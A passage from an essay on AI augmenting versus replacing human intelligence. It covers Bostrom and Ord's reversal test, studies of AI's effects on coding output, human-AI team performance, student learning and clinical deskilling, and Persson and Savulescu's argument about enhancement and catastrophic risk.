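AI might also make human scientists slightly better at their work instead of doing it for them. In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short text for the Nature Podcast, Bostrom (2008) imagined an inexpensive and completely safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the effect in a single person. But if all of the world's 10 million scientists benefited, he wrote, science would speed up by roughly as much as if it had gained 100,000 new scientists. The version published by 80,000 Hours, *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), changes this to "at least the same amount" and adds that there is good reason to think the effect would be much greater.

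Bostrom's figure is 1 per cent of 10 million scientists. It assumes that every scientist gets the benefit, and that a scientist who thinks 1 per cent better discovers 1 per cent more. If only half of research is thinking, the bottleneck formula reduces the gain to about 0.5 per cent, or 50,000 scientists, which would still be a very large gain from one drug. But his method doesn't work for very large improvements in thinking. With the same split, even instant thinking would only double the pace of research, which is equivalent to adding at most 10 million scientists with their own laboratories.

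The estimate may also be too low. If breakthroughs come mainly from a few exceptional people, a small improvement for everyone could produce many more such people. On a bell curve, raising everyone by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, increases the number of people more than four standard deviations above the old average by about half. On the other hand, new scientists, unlike a drug, also add people to learn from, which is worth a good deal on the collective-brain view.

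Whichever correction is larger, Bostrom's estimate only compares two ways of adding research capacity. It does not measure how much good another 100,000 scientists would do, which depends on the limits that Amodei lists.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had already defended enhancement in *The Reversal Test* (2006), without estimating how large its benefits would be. They consider people who think that a medically safe way of raising intelligence would make the world worse, perhaps because people would invent deadlier weapons or because only the rich could afford it. They ask these critics whether safely lowering intelligence would make the world better. Hardly anyone thinks it would, so the critics must believe that humanity is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

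A quantity that can take a wide range of values usually has few points at which both an increase and a decrease would make things worse, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if average human intelligence were at one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that critics of raising intelligence need to explain why it is, and that if they can't, we should suspect them of status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things already are. They cite a survey that offered Californian electricity customers a choice of prices and levels of reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3 per cent chose to keep what they had and only 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable service.

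The reversal test works well against the claim that intelligence only helps people to get ahead of one another. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, asked what would happen to the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge if everyone could go there. They would lose that status, but if intelligence mattered only for status, making everyone slightly less intelligent would do no harm, and few people believe that. Intelligence also helps people to find things like cures for diseases, which work just as well when everyone has them.

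Bostrom and Ord reject the possible objection that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence, as it probably has for the size of the heart. They argue that a larger brain was hard to sustain when food was scarce, and that reading and abstract reasoning matter far more now than they did on the savanna. They also think the disruption critics might point to, such as rewriting the school curriculum, would happen only once, whereas the benefits would last.

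To answer all such replies together, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply will soon give everyone mild brain damage, and that a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But letting the poison disappear leaves people just as enhanced as if they had taken the therapy without any disaster, so Bostrom and Ord argue that taking it then would have been good too.

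The main objection is that people have built their institutions around the present level of intelligence, so it would be no coincidence if that level were close to a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of explanation for height. Making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present size. Something similar could hold for intelligence. Less capable people might be unable to run existing power stations and courts, while more capable people might defeat the safeguards that now stop fraud and terrorism. If attackers gained more than defenders, the harm would recur every year. The poison example does not settle this, since our response to it may rest largely on horror at poisoning a reservoir rather than on any estimate of the consequences. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition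 to human cognitive enhancement*, likewise argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

Whether attackers would gain more than defenders is an empirical question, and the test does make critics argue that they would. But Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. The test therefore supports modest enhancement better than it supports multiplying human abilities with AI. It also does not indicate how large the benefit would be.

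### From code to software

Programmers took up AI early and use it heavily, so their work is a good test of whether more cognitive output leads to more results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

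The AI coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they increased commits, the bundles of changes that developers save, by about 180 per cent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of finished versions they released by 30 per cent. The gap between the increase in code and the increase in releases was widest for the agents that work alongside developers. These raised lines of code by 741 per cent, pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) by 65 per cent, and releases by 20 per cent.

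Developers might adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. After the first few weeks, Docker's adopters made about 23 per cent more commits than the developers they were matched with, compared with 109 per cent more for adopters of the AI agents that work alongside developers. So busyness can explain only a small part of the increase in coding.

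To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a more general version of the bottleneck formula. Suppose that one stage of the work delivers *A* times as much as before, while the human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that input can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is 0.5, this is exactly the bottleneck formula, with θ in place of *s* and *A* in place of *k*. The values that best match the autocomplete results, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, make the bottleneck tighter. With them, even an unlimited supply of free code would increase the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent and, after four more stages, releases by about 9 per cent. The agents did better than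 this because they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, so the exact numbers matter less than the steep decline across stages.

A release is also worth little if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps across four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, has risen since mid-2025, although it changed little in one of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not yet found them, and the data can't distinguish the two.

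This study shows that a very large increase in cognitive output can produce a much smaller increase in results, at least for the first few years. This counts against a simple version of step 2, because software development doesn't involve waiting for cells and has few of the physical delays on Amodei's list. But the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use and measures quality only indirectly, and its findings may not apply to other kinds of work. A 30 per cent rise in releases is also substantial, and it could grow as AI takes on the later stages. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams and more resources for releasing and maintaining software. This is close to Engelbart's view that much of the gain from a new tool comes from reorganising work around it.

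Companies can also remove a human bottleneck by requiring less work from people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues' study of 802 developers, describes a company that had introduced a "2x mandate". The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. AI-authored requests still took about 22 per cent longer to complete than others, after adjusting for size. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, so quality did not obviously suffer.

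This is some evidence that firms can ease a bottleneck without immediate harm, but it comes from a single company, and developers only reverse the mistakes they notice. It is also less reassuring for work whose mistakes can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a faulty update within minutes, but a government that made laws the same way might take years to discover what had gone wrong.

### Papers and topics

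Science is closer than app stores to what Tegmark has in mind. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues measured the use of AI in the natural sciences from early machine learning to large language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

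These figures don't show that AI would triple the output of science if everyone used it. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the difference, and scientists who adopt new methods may already be more productive or better funded. Some of the advantages are also relative. If every scientist wrote three times as many papers, the number of readers would stay the same, and the number of teams that need a leader might too.

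Hao and colleagues also found that the adoption of AI narrowed the range of topics that scientists collectively study. This matters for science as a whole because the next important discovery may lie in an area that people have stopped exploring. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may help scientists search more efficiently near what they already know while discouraging them from looking further away, and calls the net effect on scientific creativity "theoretically ambiguous". A narrower range is not always a loss, since scientists may be dropping questions that weren't worth pursuing. Neither the number of papers nor the range of topics measures how many problems science has solved.

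Hao and colleagues propose a remedy that is consistent with Amodei's point about missing data. They want AI to extend what scientists can observe and test, because systems that only analyse existing data draw research towards subjects where data already exist.

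## Augmentation and replacement in the evidence

Counting code or scientific papers shows how much people produce with AI, but not whether they have become more capable. According to step 3 of the argument, AI can make people more capable by amplifying their intelligence. Researchers test this in three ways, and a system can pass one test but fail the other two.

The simplest test is of *assisted performance*, which compares how well people do a task with and without the AI. A test of *unaided ability* takes the AI away and compares its former users with people who never had it. A test of *synergy* measures whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone.

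Suppose a clerk checks insurance claims for fraud. Out of 100 claims, she judges 70 correctly on her own, and a program judges 90 correctly. When they work together, she overrules the program on 15 claims, correcting 5 of its mistakes but introducing 10 of her own. Together they get 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 right. A year later her employer withdraws the program. She now gets only 62 right, while a colleague who never used it still gets 70.

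| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance | 85 with the program, 70 without it | 15 more right |
| Unaided ability | 62 afterwards, 70 for the colleague | 8 fewer right |
| Synergy | 85 together, 90 for the program alone | 5 fewer right |

The program's makers could truthfully say it helped her get 15 more claims right. But she lost some of her skill, and her employer would have made fewer mistakes by leaving her out.

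Augmentation requires people to perform better with the machine, but their unaided ability need not improve. The help has a drawback, though, if it leaves them less able on their own than they would otherwise have been, and they may then also find it harder to notice the machine's mistakes. Without synergy, the clerk still does better with the program than without it, but an employer who cares only about correct decisions has a reason to replace her.

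*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that records of AI use show which tasks people bring to AI and what comes out, but not whether they could later do those tasks alone. Fan claims that existing measurements can't tell us whether AI has eroded skills across the population, not that it has. Finding out requires testing people without AI.

### People and AI together

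*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large attempt to measure synergy. It combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, covering mostly older kinds of AI. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

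People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average person above about 74 per cent of those working without AI. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by an effect size of 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both.

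| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. They suggest that people who are good at a task know when to trust themselves, unlike people who are bad at it.

A rough calculation supports this. If the person's mistakes and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. The teams came within 5 percentage points of that ceiling on the birds, but fell 19 points short on the reviews. The people judging reviews may therefore have been able to correct some of the AI's mistakes, but could not tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

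The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better partner when choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and better when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though the second figure rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work offers more opportunity to divide the labour because it mixes decisions that need insight with routine work.

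The analysis leaves out any task that people or AI can't do at all on their own, which matters for step 3 because a partnership may be worth most on those tasks. Researchers also chose tasks that suited an experiment, and these may not resemble the ways people use AI at work.

A newer analysis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which produces text, code or images. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This is the same pattern as in the earlier analysis, despite a major change in the technology.

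Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI gave explanations, although explanations made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. These are associations, and the experiments that divided the task may have differed from the rest in other ways.

An unusual weakness of the new analysis is that AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which the paper calls a sanity check. The paper also warns that small studies may be exaggerating the gains over people alone, and that experiments that also test the AI by itself may not be typical. Still, the average gain in assisted performance is large enough, and appears in enough separate experiments, that it is unlikely to be a mistake.

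### Learning with an AI at hand

The best-known test of unaided ability took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports an experiment in which some of nearly a thousand pupils were given AI while they practised mathematics. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum.

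One group practised with only their notes and textbooks. Another also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers helped write those instructions. All the pupils then took an exam without any help.

During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. In the exam, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The broadcaster KQED reports that pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI. The tutor's safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but its large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. The study covered only one school and a few hours of teaching, and it used a model that is now old.

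Adults show a similar effect within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had been given the solution to every problem. It was removed without warning before the last three problems. The participants who had lost it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout.

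That comparison was probably unfair to the AI users. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by asking it. In the second experiment they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. Former AI users also skipped more problems in the first experiment, 20 per cent against 11 per cent, but the difference in the second was too small to be conclusive. Nobody's pay depended on their answers, so participants had less reason to persist than someone facing an exam or a customer.

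How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the 77 per cent for people who never had AI. This does not show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the AI. The few who said they had ignored it solved 89 per cent, well above people who never had it. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably keener or abler to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

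Professional programmers also learn less when an AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly and gave them up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

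The AI group scored an average of 50 per cent and the group without AI 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI had met more errors while working, a median of three compared with one, and had to understand them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. But all 26 people in that group completed the second program, while 4 in the other group ran out of time.

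Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
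| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People without AI took about 23 minutes, so those who used the AI and still learned saved almost no time. The only clearly faster group handed the whole task to the AI. This suggests that AI may save time largely by doing the work people would have learned from, at least when the task is new to them.

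However, the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so the table can't show that switching to a better method would have raised anyone's score. The programmers also had no use for Trio after the experiment. Shen and Tamkin expect people who use more independent agents to end up knowing even less. Anthropic, which supported their research, sells such agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

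An experiment lasting an hour can't show whether people catch up later. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months as they took up AI at different times. Their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and they spent 30 per cent less time on it, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores fell by 18 per cent in the high school entrance exam and 24 per cent in the college entrance exam, and these losses took about two years to appear in full.

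These losses are large, and the pupils showed no sign of catching up. But pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so if they turned to it when they were already losing interest in school, some of the decline would have happened anyway. Homework and exam scores moved in opposite directions, which fits the Turkish experiment and makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to lost interest.

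AI can also help people learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. They randomly assigned the students to use either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Some of those with the tutor could use it freely, and others only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor improved learning. These students had a reason to learn and a text to read, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants had no reward for solving problems and nothing to study.

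On this evidence, AI does least damage to learning when it leaves the user to reach the answer. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, generalises this, proposing that tools for reasoning should be "pre-conclusive". Such a tool might list the evidence for and against a doctor's own diagnosis and leave the doctor to decide. Koon offers design principles rather than experimental results, and in the Turkish study even pupils whose AI gave hints did only as well as those who had no AI. Such tools also face a commercial difficulty, because impatient users can switch to a product that simply answers.

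### Losing a skill already learned

Experts who rely on AI might lose a skill they already have, rather than fail to gain one as the pupils and programmers did. Researchers call this loss deskilling. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined the records of procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before and 22.4 per cent after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. That would mean they found an adenoma they could remove in six fewer patients per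 hundred.

The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. It also lists alternative explanations. The doctors were not randomly divided into users and non-users, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been falling. Each period lasted only three months, so the season could also have had an effect.

A Norwegian trial that began before the Polish results appeared found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

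| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks a little higher than at the start, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did fewer than 30 procedures each in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjust for differences between the doctors, the improvement almost disappears. So the inexperienced doctors neither learned from the AI nor lost anything by using it. The experienced doctors did about equally well in all three phases.

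The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they counted different things. After the AI was gone, the experienced Norwegians' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A loss as large as the central Polish estimate is therefore unlikely among the experienced Norwegians, but a smaller one is possible.

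Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If the AI never changed how they searched, they had little chance to become dependent on it. Deskilling would then be most likely where the AI is most useful, but nobody has tested this. It is reasonable to suspect that experts can lose skill through AI, but this has not yet been established.

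### The knowledge that people share

A community may come to know less even if every member who relies on AI makes better decisions. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, shows how this could happen, using a mathematical model of how people learn and pass on what they find.

They assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. One is general knowledge that the whole community shares, such as a drug's known effects. The other is knowledge of the particular case, such as how this patient is reacting to the drug. Each makes the other more useful, so a doctor who knows more pharmacology benefits more from examining the patient.

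They also assume that studying a particular case takes effort and, as a by-product, slightly benefits everybody else. For example, a doctor who works out why one patient reacted badly may tell colleagues or write a report. But people decide how much effort to make by considering only what they gain themselves.

Then people get an AI that advises them on particular cases. Since the advice replaces their own effort, they make less of it. Their decisions improve at first, because the advice is good and the shared knowledge is still there. But they now add less to that knowledge, and it goes out of date as the world changes. As it shrinks, studying a case becomes less rewarding, so people make even less effort.

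To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose shared knowledge loses a tenth of its value each year and people add 10 units a year. It will settle at 100 units, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. If AI advice reduces contributions to 4 units, shared knowledge will fall towards 40. If people then add only 2 units because they have less shared knowledge to build on, it will fall towards 20, and the decline will continue in the same way.

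In the model, shared knowledge eventually falls to nothing if people's effort responds strongly to what they gain from it and the AI's advice is accurate enough. Otherwise, shared knowledge settles at a lower level. A somewhat less accurate AI can therefore leave people better off in the long run than a more accurate one. Improving how people pool what they learn always helps, which fits the collective-brain view.

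The model shows what could happen; it is not a forecast. Its most questionable assumption is that new general knowledge comes from human effort. An AI that worked out for itself why patients react badly to a drug, and published the result, could replace the lost contributions. People would still have the knowledge they need, but they would depend on machines to renew it. The model also treats the accuracy of AI advice as independent of the stock of human knowledge, although today's AI systems learned largely from what people wrote. If their advice worsened as that stock aged, people might go back to investigating for themselves, or they might just get worse advice.

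### How long a partnership lasts

Chess offers the longest record of people working with machines that kept improving. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue, which Erler and Müller count as a superintelligence confined to one domain, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult computers, a month after beating him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

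In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an open chess tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than chess strength or computing power. For some years, human-computer teams like this one were the favourite example of people who wanted to reassure others about AI.

The example is out of date, because chess programs are now so much stronger than any person that a partner who overrules one is far more likely to spoil its move than to improve it. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days at a time, leading players draw nearly all their games. Human help seems to have remained useful for roughly ten to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, and Licklider had allowed about fifteen years for such partnerships.

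Chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win, so nobody has to decide what a chess program should be trying to achieve. Most work does require someone to decide that, but Vaccaro and colleagues' figures suggest that something similar happens outside chess. When the AI was the stronger partner, people gained more from having it, and the pair fell further behind the AI working alone. So if AI keeps improving and teams keep working in the same way, the case for keeping the person will get weaker even as assisted performance looks better.

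AI research itself may be moving in this direction. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in how they judge who led a project could change the figure substantially. The figure also measures who directed the work, not how good the results were. But if even half of the increase is real, many researchers went from doing the work to overseeing it within six months.

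In July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, under the direction of one engineer. Porting means rewriting software to work in a new language or setting. The agents augmented what one person could deliver, probably far beyond what Engelbart hoped for. They also replaced the engineer in writing the code, leaving the engineer to direct them and decide whether to accept the result.

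Porting a program suits AI because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The agents and the engineer can both run the two programs and compare the results. Somebody designing a new product has no such standard. This port also doesn't show whether one person can understand so much unfamiliar code well enough to repair it when the agents can't. Anthropic owns Bun, so it had more reason than most companies to make the project succeed.

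### The incentive to replace

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that businesses and researchers are pushing AI too far towards replacing people. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell the difference. In his view, AI that imitates people can substitute for them, so they lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If AI gives people new abilities instead, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they produce. Brynjolfsson also thinks AI of this kind would create far more value, because it makes new products and services possible instead of producing the old ones more cheaply.

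Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, executives and policymakers all face excessive incentives to automate, so firms may not choose augmentation even if it is worth more. In a firm, this could happen because a manager can calculate in advance the wages saved by having a machine do an existing job, but has to guess the value of a machine that lets people do something new. The manager also has to retrain the staff and perhaps share the gains with them. Where the AI does better alone than with a person, replacement may improve the results as well as save money.

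An opposing view is that people have always gained from handing over tasks. Kausik (2022), in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure*, quotes Brynjolfsson's argument and rejects the idea of regulating automation centrally. Power tools relieved workers of exhausting labour, spreadsheets replaced paper ledgers, and ageing societies will need more automation because they will have fewer young workers. Kausik agrees that the gains have gone mainly to the owners of capital, but proposes to solve this by giving all workers shares in companies.

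Kausik argued in part that people still had to design the machines, since spreadsheet programs "cannot write themselves". That was a fair description of 2022, but it is much less true now that agents can port a program like Bun. Anyone arguing for augmentation therefore needs to explain better what people will be doing.

The usual account is that as machines take over the work itself, people will set the goals and judge the results, much as Licklider proposed. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. This would count as augmentation of the larger task, and it has happened before, as with architects, who achieve more than bricklayers without laying any bricks.

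People may well keep setting goals for a long time, because they can decide what a program should do without being able to write it. It is harder for them to keep judging results. They can judge some results they couldn't have produced. For example, a patient can tell whether the pain has gone, and an engineer can compare a new version of a program with the old one by running both. But a patient can't tell that a doctor and an AI have both missed an adenoma. Judging results like that takes much the same skill as doing the work.

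The experiments give reason to worry about how people will learn to judge an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging, a skill programmers need to check an AI's code. In the hotel-review experiment, people who were worse than the AI at the task were also bad at deciding when to overrule it. Promoting people from doing the work to judging it may therefore succeed with the present generation, who learned by doing, but fail with the next.

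Employers could train people for this, for example by making junior staff do some of the work without AI. But training is expensive, and a trained employee can leave. A firm that gives its junior work to AI saves the wages now and can hope to hire experienced supervisors trained by other firms. If most firms do the same, there will be few supervisors to hire, although the shortage may take ten years to become obvious.

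## Intelligence without better motives

If AI amplifies people's intelligence without replacing them, it will also amplify the intelligence of poisoners and terrorists. Step 2 of the argument fails if added intelligence does as much harm as good, and Bostrom and Ord's reversal test left open whether greater intelligence would help attackers more than defenders.

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this danger was a reason against making people cleverer unless something also made them better. Their article, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, was about drugs, implants and genetic changes. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its five claims, which in shorter form are these:

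1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress allows ever smaller groups, and even individuals, to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed it up.
3. However rare the wish to cause such harm, some people in a population as large as humanity are bound to have it, unless moral enhancement is widespread.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
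5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse still, until people find and use an effective moral enhancement.

Moral enhancement means improving people's motives or moral judgement rather than their reasoning power. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) took it to mean giving people morally better motives. Persson and Savulescu wanted to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and thought a safe and effective way of doing so should be compulsory.

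Persson and Savulescu qualified their 2008 claim with the words "in one respect" and did not say that the harm from faster science would outweigh the benefits. They later went further, suggesting that technological progress has been bad on balance since about the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means to destroy all life, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

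### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu's example was the student who shot 32 people dead at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within minutes. They said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". He cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 tackled a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people, and probably saved them all. Harris also points to vaccines, which keep preventing deaths every year after a disease has gone.

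Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that people can save lives only when others are in danger. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu add that a life depends on countless conditions, and removing just one can end it. Killing a person takes away everything good in that person's future, whereas a rescue secures only one of the conditions for it. In the extreme case, a nuclear power could end worthwhile life on Earth for ever, but nobody could guarantee that it will continue for ever.

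They are right that chances to kill are more common than chances to save, but their argument doesn't need such a general claim. If one attack can do irreversible damage, it matters little whether someone else could do equal good elsewhere. The risk depends on how many people could carry out such an attack, how likely each is to try, and how often others would stop them.

### The arithmetic of many capable actors

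Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each does so in a given year with probability *p*. The chance that one particular person doesn't is 1 − *p*. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The table assumes that *p* is one in a million. Its last column also assumes that defences such as police work and vaccines stop 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

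| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly risk without defences | Yearly risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

As long as the risk is small, it is roughly the number of capable people (*N*) multiplied by the chance that each is willing to cause harm (*p*), so doubling either one roughly doubles the risk. Defences greatly reduce the risk, but even 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century.

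Nobody knows the value of *p*. One in a million would mean that about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would cause a catastrophe in any given year if they could, which may be a large overestimate. If only 80 would, the yearly risk from a million capable people would be about 1 per cent, even without defences. We therefore can't use the formula to estimate how much danger we are in. But the danger can rise a long way while human nature stays the same, because *N* can grow without any change in *p*. Persson and Savulescu expect *N* to grow to "perhaps millions" this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI and cyberterrorism.

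### From drugs to AI assistants

Two of Persson and Savulescu's premises do not depend on the method of enhancement. If harming is easier than helping, that is true whether an attacker takes a drug or asks a chatbot. The malicious minority also exists in both cases.

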